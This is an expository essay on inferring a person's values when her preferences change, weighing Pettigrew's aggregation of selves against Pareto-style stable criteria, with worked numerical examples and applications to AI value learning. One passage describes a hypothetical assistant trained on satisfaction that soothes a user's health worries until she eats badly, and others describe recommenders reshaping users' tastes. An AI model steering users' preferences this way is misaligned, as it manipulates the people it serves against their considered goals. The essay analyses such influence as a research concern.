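# Inferring a Person's Values When Preferences Shift: Aggregating Selves or Keeping Stable Components

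## Kinds of change in what a person prefers

Inferring a person's values means working out, from what she chooses or says, which outcomes she considers better and by how much. Economists infer values from purchases, survey researchers from questionnaires, and developers of AI systems from clicks, ratings and comparisons between pairs of answers. All of them face the difficulty that preferences vary. Someone may plan on Sunday to go running every morning and then stay in bed on Monday, or prize a quiet life at twenty and a busy one at fifty. Anyone who wants to serve such a person has to decide how to handle the conflict, and a sensible decision depends on what caused it.

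### Preferences, utilities and selves

A person who prefers one option to another ranks it higher, but what this ranking consists of is less settled. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) mentions a disposition to choose the option, a greater liking for it, and a judgement in its favour all things considered. These can easily conflict. A smoker who is trying to quit may be disposed to light a cigarette, and like it, but judge that it is better not to smoke it.

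A utility function represents the ranking by assigning each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Any numbers in the right order will do if only the order matters. Weighing one preference against another also requires the gaps between numbers to be meaningful, so that a lead of six points expresses a stronger preference than a lead of one. AI researchers more often speak of a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes or actions by how good they are and that developers use as an AI system's target.

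The evidence for such numbers comes from behaviour or from testimony. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed inferring preferences from choices, so that a person who takes an apple when she could have had an orange is taken to prefer the apple. Economists call this revealed preference. Asking her instead yields a stated preference. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, find fault with both. People lack the time and knowledge to choose perfectly, so their choices can mislead, and when asked, they may misreport what they want or be swayed by the wording of the question. Developers of recommender systems (the software that picks the next song or video) have largely given up on users' ratings because past behaviour predicts future behaviour better. That is a good reason when predicting clicks, but a much weaker one when trying to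 find out what the user values.

Behaviour also needs interpreting. A shopper who always takes the apple may prefer apples, or she may prefer oranges but consistently fail to choose them. Franklin and colleagues cite a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann showing that observation alone cannot reveal both what a person prefers and how rational she is, so the observer has to assume something about what counts as a mistake.

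A self is a person at one time or in one context, with the preferences she has there. The term doesn't imply that several people share a body. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) describes a modelling strategy that treats the person at each moment as a separate agent, who chooses the present action and leaves later actions to her future selves. *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2021) applies the idea both to whole decades of a life and to the same man at one o'clock and at five past.

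### Noise and context

A person's choices can vary even when their preferences stay the same. A man who slightly prefers tea to coffee will still end up with coffee on some mornings, because he was distracted or pressed the wrong button. AI researchers usually model this kind of noise with a rule called Boltzmann rationality, in which the chance of choosing an option is proportional to exp(k × U), where U is the option's utility and k measures how reliably the person chooses. When k is zero he picks at random, and as k grows he picks the best option more consistently. If tea is worth 3 to him and coffee 2, and k is 1, he takes tea on about 73 per cent of mornings. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn against treating every mistake as noise. People also make systematic errors, such as misjudging very small probabilities, and these do not average out as an observer collects more choices.

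In other cases a preference changes with the setting and returns when the setting does. A hungry shopper buys food that she would have left on the shelf after lunch. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review psychological evidence that hunger and arousal alter people's impatience and their attitude to risk, and that scarcity shifts their choices towards immediate relief. The wording of a question is also part of the setting. In a classic experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, people liked a medical treatment more when they heard its survival rate than when they heard its mortality rate, though the probabilities were identical.

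The medical example is more awkward for anyone inferring values. The hungry shopper did want the biscuits while she was hungry, but the patient may have had no settled view of the treatment until someone described it, in which case there was no existing preference to infer. Armstrong (2018), in *Defining the ways human values are messy*, calls values "underdefined" where a person has no strong opinion and the phrasing of the question can push the answer either way.

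Pettigrew gives an example of preferences that shift with context. At one o'clock, he most wants to spend five minutes on social media, would next prefer not to log on at all, and least wants to spend thirty minutes. Once he has logged on, he most wants to spend thirty minutes and least wants to have stayed away. When he logs off, his first ranking returns. If he acts on his preferences at each moment, he spends thirty minutes, which he ranks last both before and after.

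### Present bias

Being on the site changes Pettigrew's ranking, and the approach of a date can have a similar effect. O'Donoghue and Rabin imagine a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. They suggest that virtually everyone would choose the seven hours if asked in February, but that on the morning of 1 April most people would be inclined to put the work off and do eight hours later.

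They call the underlying tendency present bias: extra weight on the immediate moment, which makes plans reverse when the moment arrives. The usual formula, which Phelps and Pollak introduced in 1968 and Laibson took up in the 1990s, has two parameters. Write u(t) for the utility that a person experiences at time t. Then, as she sees things at time t, the value of a course of events is

u(t) + β × [δ × u(t+1) + δ² × u(t+2) + δ³ × u(t+3) + …]

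Both parameters lie between 0 and 1. Delta (δ) represents ordinary impatience and reduces utility by the same proportion for each step of delay. Beta (β) multiplies all future utility once, regardless of the delay. When β is 1, the formula becomes exponential discounting, the standard assumption in economics. Under exponential discounting, a person never reverses her ranking of two dated rewards just because they are closer, since each step towards them increases both values by the same factor. When β is below 1, the nearer reward gets an additional increase in value on the day it becomes the present, because β no longer applies to it.

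Suppose a person with β = 0.5 and δ = 1 can choose between a reward of 10 at time 1 and a reward of 15 at time 2.

| Seen from | 10 at time 1 | 15 at time 2 | What she prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time 0 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 | To wait for the 15 |
| Time 1 | 10 | 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 | To take the 10 |

At time 0 she plans to wait, and at time 1 she takes the 10. She has learned nothing in between, and the rewards have not changed. A weaker bias would also produce the reversal, because she takes the 10 whenever 15 × β is less than 10, which is true for any β below two thirds. For the April work, if δ is again 1 and each hour is equally unpleasant, any β below seven eighths produces a reversal.

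An observer who questions this person at time 0 will correctly record a preference for the 15, and one who watches her at time 1 will correctly record a preference for the 10. What she expects of her own future behavior provides a little more evidence. O'Donoghue and Rabin distinguish naive people, who expect to keep to their plans, from sophisticated people, who know they will be tempted and may therefore limit their future options, for example by joining a Christmas club that locks their savings away until December. They think most people are partly naive and partly sophisticated. Christmas clubs show that some earlier selves distrust the later ones and will go to some trouble to overrule them. The formula has no bearing on whether they are entitled to do so.

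### Learning, value change and induced change

A woman orders the mussels every Friday until she hears that the kitchen buys them frozen, then switches to the soup. Her choice has changed because she learned something about the options, but she likes fresh seafood as much as before. A rough test for such cases is whether the earlier self would have made the later choice if she had known what the later self knows. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that an AI system can handle such changes fairly easily, at least in principle, by aiming at what the person would prefer if she were better informed.

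Pettigrew considers the proposal that every apparent change of preference works this way, with a fixed desire underneath and only the facts changing. He traces it to the economists Stigler and Becker, among others. It fits well with his example of someone who prefers a rollercoaster to a steam train at twenty but prefers the train at ninety. We can say that he has always wanted physical pleasure, and that his ageing body has changed what provides it.

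Adopting a child is a harder case. Pettigrew imagines a person with a close group of friends who gives much of his free time to an evening club for disabled adults. The person prefers this life to a parent's life, but he knows that if he adopted a child, he would come to love the child and prefer to spend most of his time on the child's happiness. Pettigrew sees no obvious fixed desire that the friends and the club serve now and that the child would serve later. A defender of the proposal can always name something vague enough, such as a desire for a meaningful life, but an observer couldn't use such a vague desire to predict which life the person will prefer.

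If no fixed desire explains the difference, the person has undergone value change, meaning that he now cares about different things. This can happen slowly, as when somebody's politics drift over thirty years. It can also be foreseen, as with Pettigrew's police recruit, who prizes independence and joins knowing that new officers nearly always take on the more conformist values of the force. In cases of value change, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe, the later preferences are no more informed or rational than the earlier ones, so better information is no reason to favor them. The line between value change and learning is not sharp, however. A diagnosis of serious illness gives the patient facts about her future, and Pettigrew notes that it may also jolt her into caring about different things. So if her preferences change after the diagnosis, that does not prove that the diagnosis only informed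 her.

The last source is induced change, a change in preferences caused by the system that learns from them or serves them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman, Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard those instructions and order fast food. This could be present bias or a change of heart. In a second version of the story, the developers have trained the assistant to maximize Alice's future satisfaction, and during training it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than continually encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and truly satisfied, though the Alice who made the first request might be horrified.

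Recommender systems can cause a milder change in preferences. Franklin and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which what people want affects what they do, and what they do affects what they later want. A system that learns from clicks and then chooses what to show next can therefore gradually alter the taste it is measuring. Kanwal and Tran give the example of a weekend of YouTube recommendations turning a casual listener into an obsessed fan.

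A change is classed as induced because of its cause, so an induced change can also fall under another heading. The assistant may have left Alice with false beliefs about fast food, or it may have made her care less about her health. Carroll and colleagues combine beliefs, preferences and emotions into a single "cognitive state", which is reasonable in a study of AI influence through any channel. But the difference matters to someone trying to find out what Alice values, because telling her the truth can correct a false belief but not a change in what she cares about.

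Armstrong classifies values differently. Besides underdefined values, he describes "changeable" ones, which can shift with new information, social pressure, or a change of role, and "manipulable" ones, which clever humans as well as AI systems might exploit. He also describes "contradictory" values, which can conflict without any change over time. For example, a person can want to enjoy her food and want to be thin at the same moment. To an observer, this conflict may well look like an effect of context if she shows one desire in the kitchen and the other in front of a mirror.

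### Nora's free hour

In an invented example of this conflict, Nora has one self for weekday mornings, another for weekday evenings and a third for weekends. Each self rates four ways of spending an hour from 0 to 10.

| Activity | Weekday morning | Weekday evening | Weekend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| See friends | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| Watch a series | 1 | 9 | 4 |
| Scroll a feed | 0 | 1 | 0 |

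An AI assistant must plan one free hour for her. Her morning self wants to study, her evening self wants to watch the series, and her weekend self wants to see friends. The ratings also don't show why she gave them. Her evening rating of 9 for the series may come from tiredness, which is a matter of context, or from present bias, if the evening is when the series is within reach. It may also come from a streaming service that has spent a year learning how to keep her watching.

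The assistant has two main ways to handle Nora's shifting preferences. It can aggregate them, which means combining the preferences of all her selves into one ranking or utility function. For instance, it can take a weighted average of the selves' utilities, as Pettigrew favours, where a self's weight is a number for how much that self counts. Or it can keep only the stable component of her preferences, which stays about the same across times and contexts, and set aside the passing component, which belongs to one occasion, mood or setting.

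## Adding up a person's selves with weights

Pettigrew makes the fullest case for aggregation in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), a draft of his 2019 book. The adoption example comes from his own life. For over a decade he could not decide whether to become a parent. He had seen some of his friends' values change when they had children, and knew his own might too.

If he decided only by his present values, he would stay child-free, and he would never choose to change his values unless the change served the ones he already had. If he decided only by the values he would have as a parent, he would treat everything he cares about now as irrelevant. Pettigrew objects to both policies because each makes one self a dictator over the others, and he wants a rule that lets a person weigh her present values against those she would come to have.

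### Ways of avoiding the sum

Weights would be unnecessary if a fixed desire lay beneath every apparent change in preference, as with the rollercoaster and the steam train. Pettigrew accepts this account for such small matters. A defender can extend it to parents by supposing that people always want to have whatever they prefer at the time. The value of a life is then the sum of how well each moment satisfies the preferences the person has at that moment.

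Pettigrew has two objections to this sum. The first is that a woman may long to have written a novel, take no pleasure in writing it, and expect to stop caring about it once it is finished. She never gets what she wants at the time she wants it, so the sum counts against writing, yet few people would call her irrational for starting. The second involves the police recruit, whom he calls Aneri. She could become a conservation officer instead, which would suit her current values, but police work would change her values and then suit the new ones very slightly better. The sum requires her to join the police, however small the gain and however large the change in her values. Pettigrew asks what it would mean to value something if a person would happily give it up for so little.

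Perhaps Aneri should ask which values she would like to have. Edna Ullmann-Margalit, a philosopher who wrote about life-changing decisions, proposed something close to this. Pettigrew calls it the utility of utilities, because it gives a person second-order utilities for having various first-order ones. It works for a man who values only seriousness but wishes he enjoyed frivolity a little more. He should spend time with his wittier friend. But second-order utilities often change along with first-order ones. A child-free person may be glad to prefer that life, then become a parent and be glad to prefer parenthood. Moving up to third-order utilities starts a regress. Pettigrew also sees no reason why the higher level should win, since a person whose utilities at two levels conflict could resolve the conflict by changing either.

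In a review of Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Strohmaier (2021) suggests that higher-order utilities deserve more than the three pages the book gives them, especially as they return in a later chapter. The complaint is fair, because a person might still use second-order utilities to help set the weights, even though Pettigrew's objections show that they can't settle every case by themselves.

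The last proposal Pettigrew rejects is that there is one true utility function, and a person's values are her best estimates of it. A change in her values is then a change in belief. Effie, who is twenty, thinks it equally likely that the true value of army life is 9 or 1, so she values it at 5. She expects that by thirty she will have become more confident and will value it at either 8.2 or 1.8, which she thinks equally likely. The average of those is also 5, so it makes no difference whether she decides by her present values or by her expectation of her future ones. But for this to work generally, there must be a fact about whether playing in a band is better than studying physics, and about exactly how much better. Pettigrew grants that some things are objectively worse than others, but he finds it implausible that there are facts of this kind.

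### The rule

With those proposals out of the way, Pettigrew treats a person as a group whose members are her past, present and possible future selves. Each state of the world, in his framework, specifies what happens and also what utilities the person has at each time. The value of an action a is then

V(a) = the sum over all states s of P(s if a) × [w₁ × U₁(s) + w₂ × U₂(s) + … + wₙ × Uₙ(s)]

P stands for her credences, meaning how likely she now thinks each state is if she takes the action. U₁ to Uₙ are the utilities of her selves in that state, and w₁ to wₙ are their weights, which are never negative and add up to 1. She should choose the action with the highest V.

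In a version of Aneri's choice where police work brings a larger gain, her present self rates a police career at 3 and a conservation career at 5. If she joins the police, her later self will rate that career at 10. If she goes into conservation, her values will stay the same and her later self will rate that career at 5. If she ignores her past self and gives a weight of p to her present self and 1 − p to her later self, the police career scores 3p + 10(1 − p) and the conservation career scores 5. The police career scores higher if p is below five sevenths, or about 0.71. So she may change her values for a life her later self would rate more highly, but she may also refuse if she gives enough weight to what she cares about now.

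The formula includes only selves who exist in the state under consideration, and each rates only that state. It therefore leaves out how the parent Pettigrew might have become would rate the childless life. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, reached a related conclusion about someone who would prefer to be single if she married and married if she stayed single. He argues that how a person would have felt about a life if she had never led it is irrelevant to what prudence requires. Suppose she would rate marriage at 6 and single life at 8 if she married, and marriage at 7 and single life at 5 if she stayed single. Leaving earlier selves aside, Pettigrew's rule favours marriage, because it compares only her rating of each life when she leads it, 6 for marriage and 5 for single life.

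Pettigrew averages utilities across selves but uses only current credences, and he defends the difference as fair. Everyone's beliefs aim at the truth, so if a person deciding for a group listens to what everyone believes and then uses her own best estimate, no member can complain. But if she listens to what everyone values and then acts on her own values, the others can complain, because values have no common aim. He thinks the same applies among a person's selves.

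Pettigrew distinguishes local utilities, which record what a self values at a time, from decision-making utilities, which the person ought to act on. This answers the possible objection that a person's present utilities already include whatever concern she has for her other selves, so there is nothing left to add. Aneri's present taste for a little independence is a local utility, and she can't consult it to decide how far to defer to a later self who has lost that taste. The answer depends on Pettigrew's view that utilities are real psychological states. The distinction has little basis for an economist who treats utilities as a summary of choices.

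### Why utilities, and why an average

Combining the selves' preferences directly is difficult because Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings can satisfy three conditions that look modest: if everyone prefers A to B, the group should too; no member should be a dictator; and the group's ranking of A and B should depend only on how the members rank those two. Pettigrew would give up the last condition, since where someone places the other options can suggest how strongly she prefers A to B. The Borda count, a voting method that scores options by their position in each ranking, uses this information. Pettigrew's main complaint about rankings is that they give only weak evidence of how strong a preference is, which he illustrates by comparing two groups of three people.

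| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of A | 10, 4, 7 (average 7) | 5, 1, 6 (average 4) |
| Ratings of B | 1, 5, 3 (average 3) | 4, 10, 4 (average 6) |

In both groups, the first and third members prefer A and the second prefers B, so any method that uses only rankings has to treat the groups alike. But their averages differ, because the second member of the second group cares a great deal about B.

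A method could instead average expected utilities, which already combine what each self values with what she thinks likely. In Pettigrew's example, Maura and Noni are deciding whether to see a film called *Washington*, which is either a biopic or a political drama. Maura would rate the biopic at 3 and the drama at −5, Noni would do the reverse, and both rate staying at home at 0. Each is 75 per cent confident that it is the film she would like, so each expects 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 5 = 1 from going, and both want to go. But if they average their ratings first, each film comes out at −1, so staying at home is better whichever film is showing. Pettigrew regards the agreement in cases like this as superficial, because the parties hold it for incompatible reasons. He concludes that we should combine their credences and utilities separately, and then derive the verdict. Anyone who thinks that selves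 should always get what they unanimously prefer will object to this conclusion.

The philosopher Matthias Hild identified another problem with averaging, which is that the verdict can depend on how finely someone describes the outcomes. If Maura and Noni had described the outing only as "seeing *Washington*", each would have rated it at 1 and the average would have favoured going. Pettigrew shows that his own rule has this problem. In one of his examples, adopting a girl called Sophie scores 2 if the description stops at adoption, but 0 if it distinguishes an introverted Sophie from an extroverted one. Not adopting scores 1 in both versions. His remedy is to describe outcomes so finely that no past, present or possible future self would change any rating after learning more. This would be hard for a person to do, and much harder for an assistant that has watched Nora make a few hundred choices.

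Averaging also needs a defence, since a median or a geometric mean would combine the numbers too. Pettigrew offers a principle of minimal mutilation, the principle that a compromise should be no further than necessary from the views it combines. Suppose Omar rates the cinema at 3 and darts at 6, Pepijn rates them at 8 and 9, and Quentin at 6 and 3. A compromise of 6 for the cinema and 1 for darts is needlessly far from their ratings, because 6 and 4 is closer to all three. If we plot the three pairs of ratings as points, the weighted averages fill the triangle between them. For every point outside the triangle, some point within it is closer to all three corners, whereas any move from a point within the triangle takes us further from at least one corner.

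The proof requires ordinary straight-line distance, which Pettigrew derives from five conditions on how to measure disagreement. One of them is that two people grow no further apart when they consider a new option and rate it identically. A critic who rejects one of the five can still defend the median. Pettigrew also argues for averages on the grounds that expected utility is itself a weighted average. It combines the verdicts a person would reach if she knew which state she was in, weighted by her credences. Someone who already accepts expected utility can hardly find averaging strange. But the argument from distance does not exclude a dictator, because the triangle includes its corners, where a single self has all the weight.

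### Putting Nora's selves on one scale

Nora's assistant can now add up her three selves' ratings of each activity for her free hour. If the selves have equal weight, the totals rank the activities in the same order as the averages would.

| Activity | Morning + evening + weekend | Total | Total with evening ratings tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 9 + 2 + 5 | 16 | 20 |
| See friends | 6 + 5 + 8 | 19 | 29 |
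| Watch a series | 1 + 9 + 4 | 14 | 32 |
| Scroll a feed | 0 + 1 + 0 | 1 | 3 |

Friends come first overall, although only her weekend self ranked them first. If the assistant multiplies the evening ratings by more than 2.25, for example by tripling them, the series comes first instead.

Nothing in Nora's evening preferences rules out the tripling. Utilities resemble temperatures, which we can record in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Changing the scale preserves the order of the temperatures and the relative sizes of the gaps between them, and only these carry information. Pettigrew, following Frank Ramsey and the founders of game theory, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, suggests measuring utilities by the risks that a person will take. On her evening ratings, Nora should be indifferent between seeing friends for certain and an even chance of the series or the feed, because 5 is halfway between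 1 and 9. She should still be indifferent after the ratings are tripled, because 15 is halfway between 3 and 27. The assistant therefore can't find out whether to triple her ratings by offering her gambles in the evening.

The assistant therefore needs a way to compare the selves. It could set each self's worst option at 0 and best option at 1. In Nora's case, this would cancel the tripling and put friends first again. Pettigrew objects that a man could then raise the utility of a lemon ice cream by imagining something worse than his current worst option, because the new option would be set at 0 and the ice cream would move up the scale. The economist John Harsanyi proposed that an observer imagine being each person and judge whether she would rather be Ben with one outcome or Camille with another. Pettigrew is not sure he could do this accurately for himself as a parent. L. A. Paul, whose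 book *Transformative Experience* started much of the recent debate, argues that people cannot do it.

Pettigrew argues that Aneri's change in values after joining the police affects her rating of every complete outcome, because each one includes her career. This is true even of outcomes that include something she may like as much as before, such as chocolate ice cream. The gap between two outcomes that differ only in the ice cream's flavour may stay constant, which would fix the unit of her later scale but leave its zero open. The zero doesn't matter for Nora's hour, because adding 10 to every evening rating raises every activity's total equally. But it matters for Aneri, because her police self exists only if she joins the police, so adding 10 to that self's ratings would favour joining.

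In Pettigrew's own solution, which he calls matching intervals, a person compares a change in how much she values one thing with a gap between how much she values two things. One evening Nora might judge that her wish to watch the series has grown since the morning by as much as she preferred studying to the series that morning. That gap was 9 − 1 = 8, so her evening rating for the series is 1 + 8 = 9. She might also judge that her wish to see friends has fallen by as much as she preferred the series to the feed that morning. That gap was 1, so her evening rating for seeing friends is 6 − 1 = 5. Two such judgements fix both the unit and the zero, and rule out the tripled numbers.

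Pettigrew thinks it is reasonable to ask this of people, since they need only compare differences, not judge the absolute strength of a desire. It probably is reasonable for Nora, who has been both selves within the day and will be both again tomorrow. But a person deciding whether to become a parent must make the comparison for a self he has never been. A parent can say how far her feelings have moved, but only after she has made the decision. Other parents' reports can reduce a prospective parent's uncertainty but not remove it. The method is therefore most reliable for moods and settings that recur, and least reliable for the life-changing choices that led Pettigrew to propose his rule.

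### How much each self should count

Once the ratings are on one scale, someone still has to choose the weights. Tripling the evening ratings produces the same ranking as giving Nora's evening self three fifths of the total weight and each of the others one fifth. If the other two share the remaining weight equally, the series ranks first whenever the evening self has more than about 53 per cent of the total.

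Pettigrew briefly sets out his view of the weights in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a blog post for Open for Debate. The present self makes the decisions until the next self takes over. Its decisions affect future selves, so it owes them some weight, though it may be allowed to favour itself a little. It may also owe weight to past selves if they made sacrifices that put the person where she is now. A physicist who wanted to be a musician when she was young need not join a band to please her younger self, but Pettigrew thinks her younger self has some claim if she gave up a great deal for something the physicist now enjoys. He compares this to a moral duty and admits that it doesn't determine exact weights.

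*Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* (Burri, 2022) describes Pettigrew's idea, taken from the philosopher Derek Parfit, that a person may reasonably give more weight to selves more closely connected to her present self, for instance by shared memories and similar values. This weighting guards against alienation and stops her from abandoning her values as soon as some other set would be easier to satisfy.

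Burri doubts that Pettigrew's rule gives enough guidance. In Pettigrew's example, Fernando can bind himself to give a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to do this now but knows that when he retires he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Closeness gives his present self more weight, so he should make the commitment. Burri adds the case of Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will want to give to charity later. By the same reasoning, she should commit the money to portraits. Burri finds it at least as reasonable to give Fernanda's later self more weight, because its values are morally better. Pettigrew's rule allows that judgement and the opposite one equally well. The only rational constraint Burri finds on the weights is that they add up to 1.

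Pettigrew can concede most of this. He separates what rationality requires from what is reasonable, and offers considerations about weights without claiming that the list is complete. Burri doubts that any work in decision theory could do much better. The concession is more serious when someone else sets the weights. Aneri can take responsibility for her own weights, even though raising her present self's weight from 0.70 to 0.75 would change which career she chooses. If an assistant makes the choice for her, its developers have in effect decided how loyal she should be to her present values.

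Weights that favour nearby selves also expose a person to exploitation. Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who later reviewed the book, had raised this objection to Parfit's defence of caring less about the distant future. Suppose Nora's present self gets 60 per cent of the weight and the others get 20 per cent each. With her ratings, studying scores 6.8 and the series 3.2 in the morning, but in the evening the series scores 6.4 and studying 4. If Nora starts the day with an evening booked for the series, she will pay a small fee in the morning to switch to studying, and another in the evening to switch back. She ends up with her original plan after paying two fees, and a trader could repeat this every day.

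Pettigrew argues that being exploitable in this way does not make a person irrational. The argument has some force if we take Nora's division into selves seriously, since two neighbours with different tastes could lose money to the same trader even though each acted sensibly. But Nora's selves share a bank account, and an assistant that looks after it should try to avoid the fees. It can do so with any weights that stay the same throughout the day. With equal weights, for example, it would recommend seeing her friends whether she asked in the morning or in the evening.

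Paul's objections concern what a person can know about her later selves and whose decision it is. If a person cannot know what parenthood will be like for him until he is a parent, he has no utility to enter in the sum for his future self. But the formula allows for ignorance, because its states specify utilities as well as events. A man who thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that he would come to rate parenthood at 9, and a 30 per cent chance that he would rate it at 2, can use the expected figure of 6.9. He would get these percentages mostly from what other parents report, and Paul objects that choosing a life from statistics about other people is inauthentic. The natural reply is that the statistics are only evidence about what he himself would value, much as a patient relies on other patients' results when choosing a treatment. This seems right, but it leaves the worry that he is deferring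 to a stranger. The best way to address that worry is to give the present self a substantial weight.

### Aggregation in AI value learning

Stuart Armstrong, who catalogued the ways human values are messy, has also outlined how an AI system might build a single utility function out of them. He starts with units smaller than selves, which he calls partial preferences. A person forms one when she pictures two situations that differ in some limited way and finds one of them better. Nora has a partial preference if, while picturing tonight, she thinks a lively dinner would be better than another episode. The system would collect many such judgements, including contradictory ones, and combine them, weighting each partly by how strongly she feels it and partly by her meta-preferences (her preferences about her own preferences).

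This gives second-order attitudes the role that Pettigrew's objections left open. Suppose Nora wishes the series had less of a hold on her in the evenings, so the system halves the weight of that one preference. Even on the tripled ratings, the series falls from 32 to 18.5 and friends return to first place with 29. Her wish changes the sum without overruling her other preferences. But meta-preferences can also vary. In the morning Nora may want to want less television, and in the evening she may want to stop nagging herself about it. If the system weights those wishes by still higher-order ones, Pettigrew's regress returns, and the designers eventually have to supply a starting rule of their own.

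Other proposals for value learning would aggregate types of preference: wanting, liking and approving. These can conflict, as they do in a smoker who is trying to quit. In an invented example, smoking might score 8 for wanting, 6 for liking and 0 for approving, while abstaining scores 2, 4 and 10. With equal weights, smoking totals 14 and abstaining 16. An AI system would need different evidence for each type. Clicks and purchases mostly reveal wanting, a rating given afterwards is better evidence of liking, and finding out what someone approves of usually requires asking them a considered question.

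Scales are harder to compare here than they were between Nora's selves. If the system triples the numbers for wanting, smoking wins by 30 to 20. Offering the smoker gambles won't settle whether it should triple them, because gambles measure how much he wants things, which is only one of the three types. Matching intervals would not help much either. Nora could compare her evening wish for the series with her morning wish because both were wishes. It is much less clear what the smoker would be comparing if someone asked him whether his craving is stronger than his disapproval.

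## Keeping only what every self agrees on

An assistant that cannot put Nora's selves on one scale, or justify any particular weights for them, can still act on what they all accept. The agreement criterion ranks one option above another only if no self disagrees. Given Nora's ratings of her four activities, it ranks three of the six possible pairs and leaves the other three unranked.

| Pair | Morning prefers | Evening prefers | Weekend prefers | Agreement criterion |
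|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study or friends | Study | Friends | Friends | Silent |
| Study or series | Study | Series | Study | Silent |
| Friends or series | Friends | Series | Friends | Silent |
| Any of these or the feed | The other activity | The other activity | The other activity | The feed ranks lower |

Keeping only what every self agrees on is the strictest way to keep the stable component of Nora's preferences, because it keeps a preference only if every self shares it. It is also the weakest form of aggregation. Economists call it the Pareto rule when they apply it to a group, where one outcome is better than another if everyone prefers it. Since all of Nora's selves rate friends above the feed, friends will score higher in any weighted average, whether or not the assistant triples the evening ratings. If one self disagrees about a pair, the assistant can reverse the ranking by giving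 that self enough weight. The rule therefore keeps only the rankings that every set of weights would produce.

The Pareto rule also meets all three of Arrow's conditions for combining rankings. His proof does not apply to it because the proof covers only methods that rank every pair, and the Pareto rule leaves some pairs unranked.

### Building the criterion from choices

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008 working paper; final version 2009) constructs the criterion from choices alone, without ratings. It describes each choice by its menu and by an ancillary condition, a feature of the situation that may affect behaviour but that a planner acting for the person should ignore. Examples are the time of choosing, the default option and the way the alternatives are presented. A person unambiguously chooses x over y, written x P* y, if she never picks y when x is also on the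 menu, whatever the ancillary condition. She need not pick x, since the menu may contain something she likes better than both.

Deciding which features are ancillary takes judgement. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would change if somebody else chose on the person's behalf. A red car is red whoever picks it, so its colour belongs to the option. The time at which the person chooses would change, so it is ancillary. Hunger can be ancillary or part of the option, depending on when it occurs. In a later restatement of the framework, Bernheim imagines a man called Norman who orders lunch a week ahead and may pick a sandwich if he orders while hungry and a salad if he has just eaten. His hunger when he orders is ancillary because, unlike his hunger when he eats, it does not affect the meal.

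The same question arises for Nora, whose selves disagree only if they are rating the same free hour. If her evening self rates the series highly because she enjoys television more when she is tired, then an hour of television at nine in the evening is a different option from an hour at nine in the morning, and her selves may not disagree.

### No cycles and no overruling

A criterion that ranked x above y, y above z and z above x would be useless for picking among the three. Bernheim and Rangel show that P* never produces such a cycle. Suppose it did, and the person was offered all three options. She couldn't pick y because x is available, z because y is available, or x because z is available. But they assume that she picks something from every menu, so the cycle is impossible. The same argument rules out longer cycles.

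The proof also assumes that every finite menu is among the choices that count. In one of their examples, a person picks a over b, b over c and c over a when she sees them in pairs, but picks a when she sees all three. With every menu included, a ranks above b and b above c, but the criterion doesn't rank a against c because she has picked each of them when the other was available. If an observer has only the pairs, the ranking is circular. Developers who collect only comparisons between pairs of answers could run into this problem.

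Because there are no cycles, any finite menu has at least one option that no other option on it beats. The lack of cycles also protects Nora from the trader who charged her one fee in the morning and another in the evening. An assistant that pays only for unambiguous improvements would refuse both trades, because the criterion doesn't rank studying against the series.

Bernheim and Rangel call P* "the most discerning welfare criterion that never overrules choice". A criterion never overrules choice if, whenever a person picks y from a menu, it ranks nothing else on that menu above y. A criterion that ranked no options would pass this test, but P* ranks as many pairs as any criterion can without failing it. If another criterion ranks x above y and P* doesn't, then the person picked y on some occasion when x was available, so the other criterion overrules that choice.

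By this criterion, nobody can improve on what Nora picks for herself. The criterion ranks the feed last, but she never picks the feed when she has something else to do, so blocking it wouldn't help her. The ranking is useful only when her options change or when someone else chooses for her, as the assistant does.

### Selves at different times

The definition of P* does not mention selves, but Bernheim and Rangel prove that P* coincides with the Pareto rule across selves under two assumptions. Any ancillary condition must be able to occur with any menu, and within each condition the person must choose as if she were maximizing one utility function. Nora meets both if each of her selves could face any menu of activities. If all of them rate friends above the feed, she never picks the feed when friends are available. Conversely, if she never picks the feed when friends are available, each self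 must prefer friends, because each could face a menu with only those two options. An economist can therefore apply the Pareto rule to selves without claiming that a person contains several decision-makers. Carroll and colleagues later used a similar rule in ParetoUD, an objective for AI systems that can influence their users.

Present bias violates the first condition, because nobody can choose at time 2 what to consume at time 1. Bernheim and Rangel therefore derive a separate test for it. To test whether plan A ranks above plan B, they value B as the person's first self does, multiplying all future utility by β once. They discount A more heavily, multiplying by β again for each further step of delay. Plan A ranks above plan B only if its value is still higher.

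When β is 0.5 and δ is 1, the criterion doesn't rank either option higher in the choice between 10 at time 1 and 15 at time 2. For waiting to rank higher, 0.25 × 15 = 3.75 would have to be greater than 0.5 × 10 = 5. For taking the 10 to rank higher, 5 would have to be greater than 0.5 × 15 = 7.5. Waiting would rank higher if the later reward were above 20, since even the self at time 1 would then wait, and taking the 10 would rank higher if the later reward were below 10.

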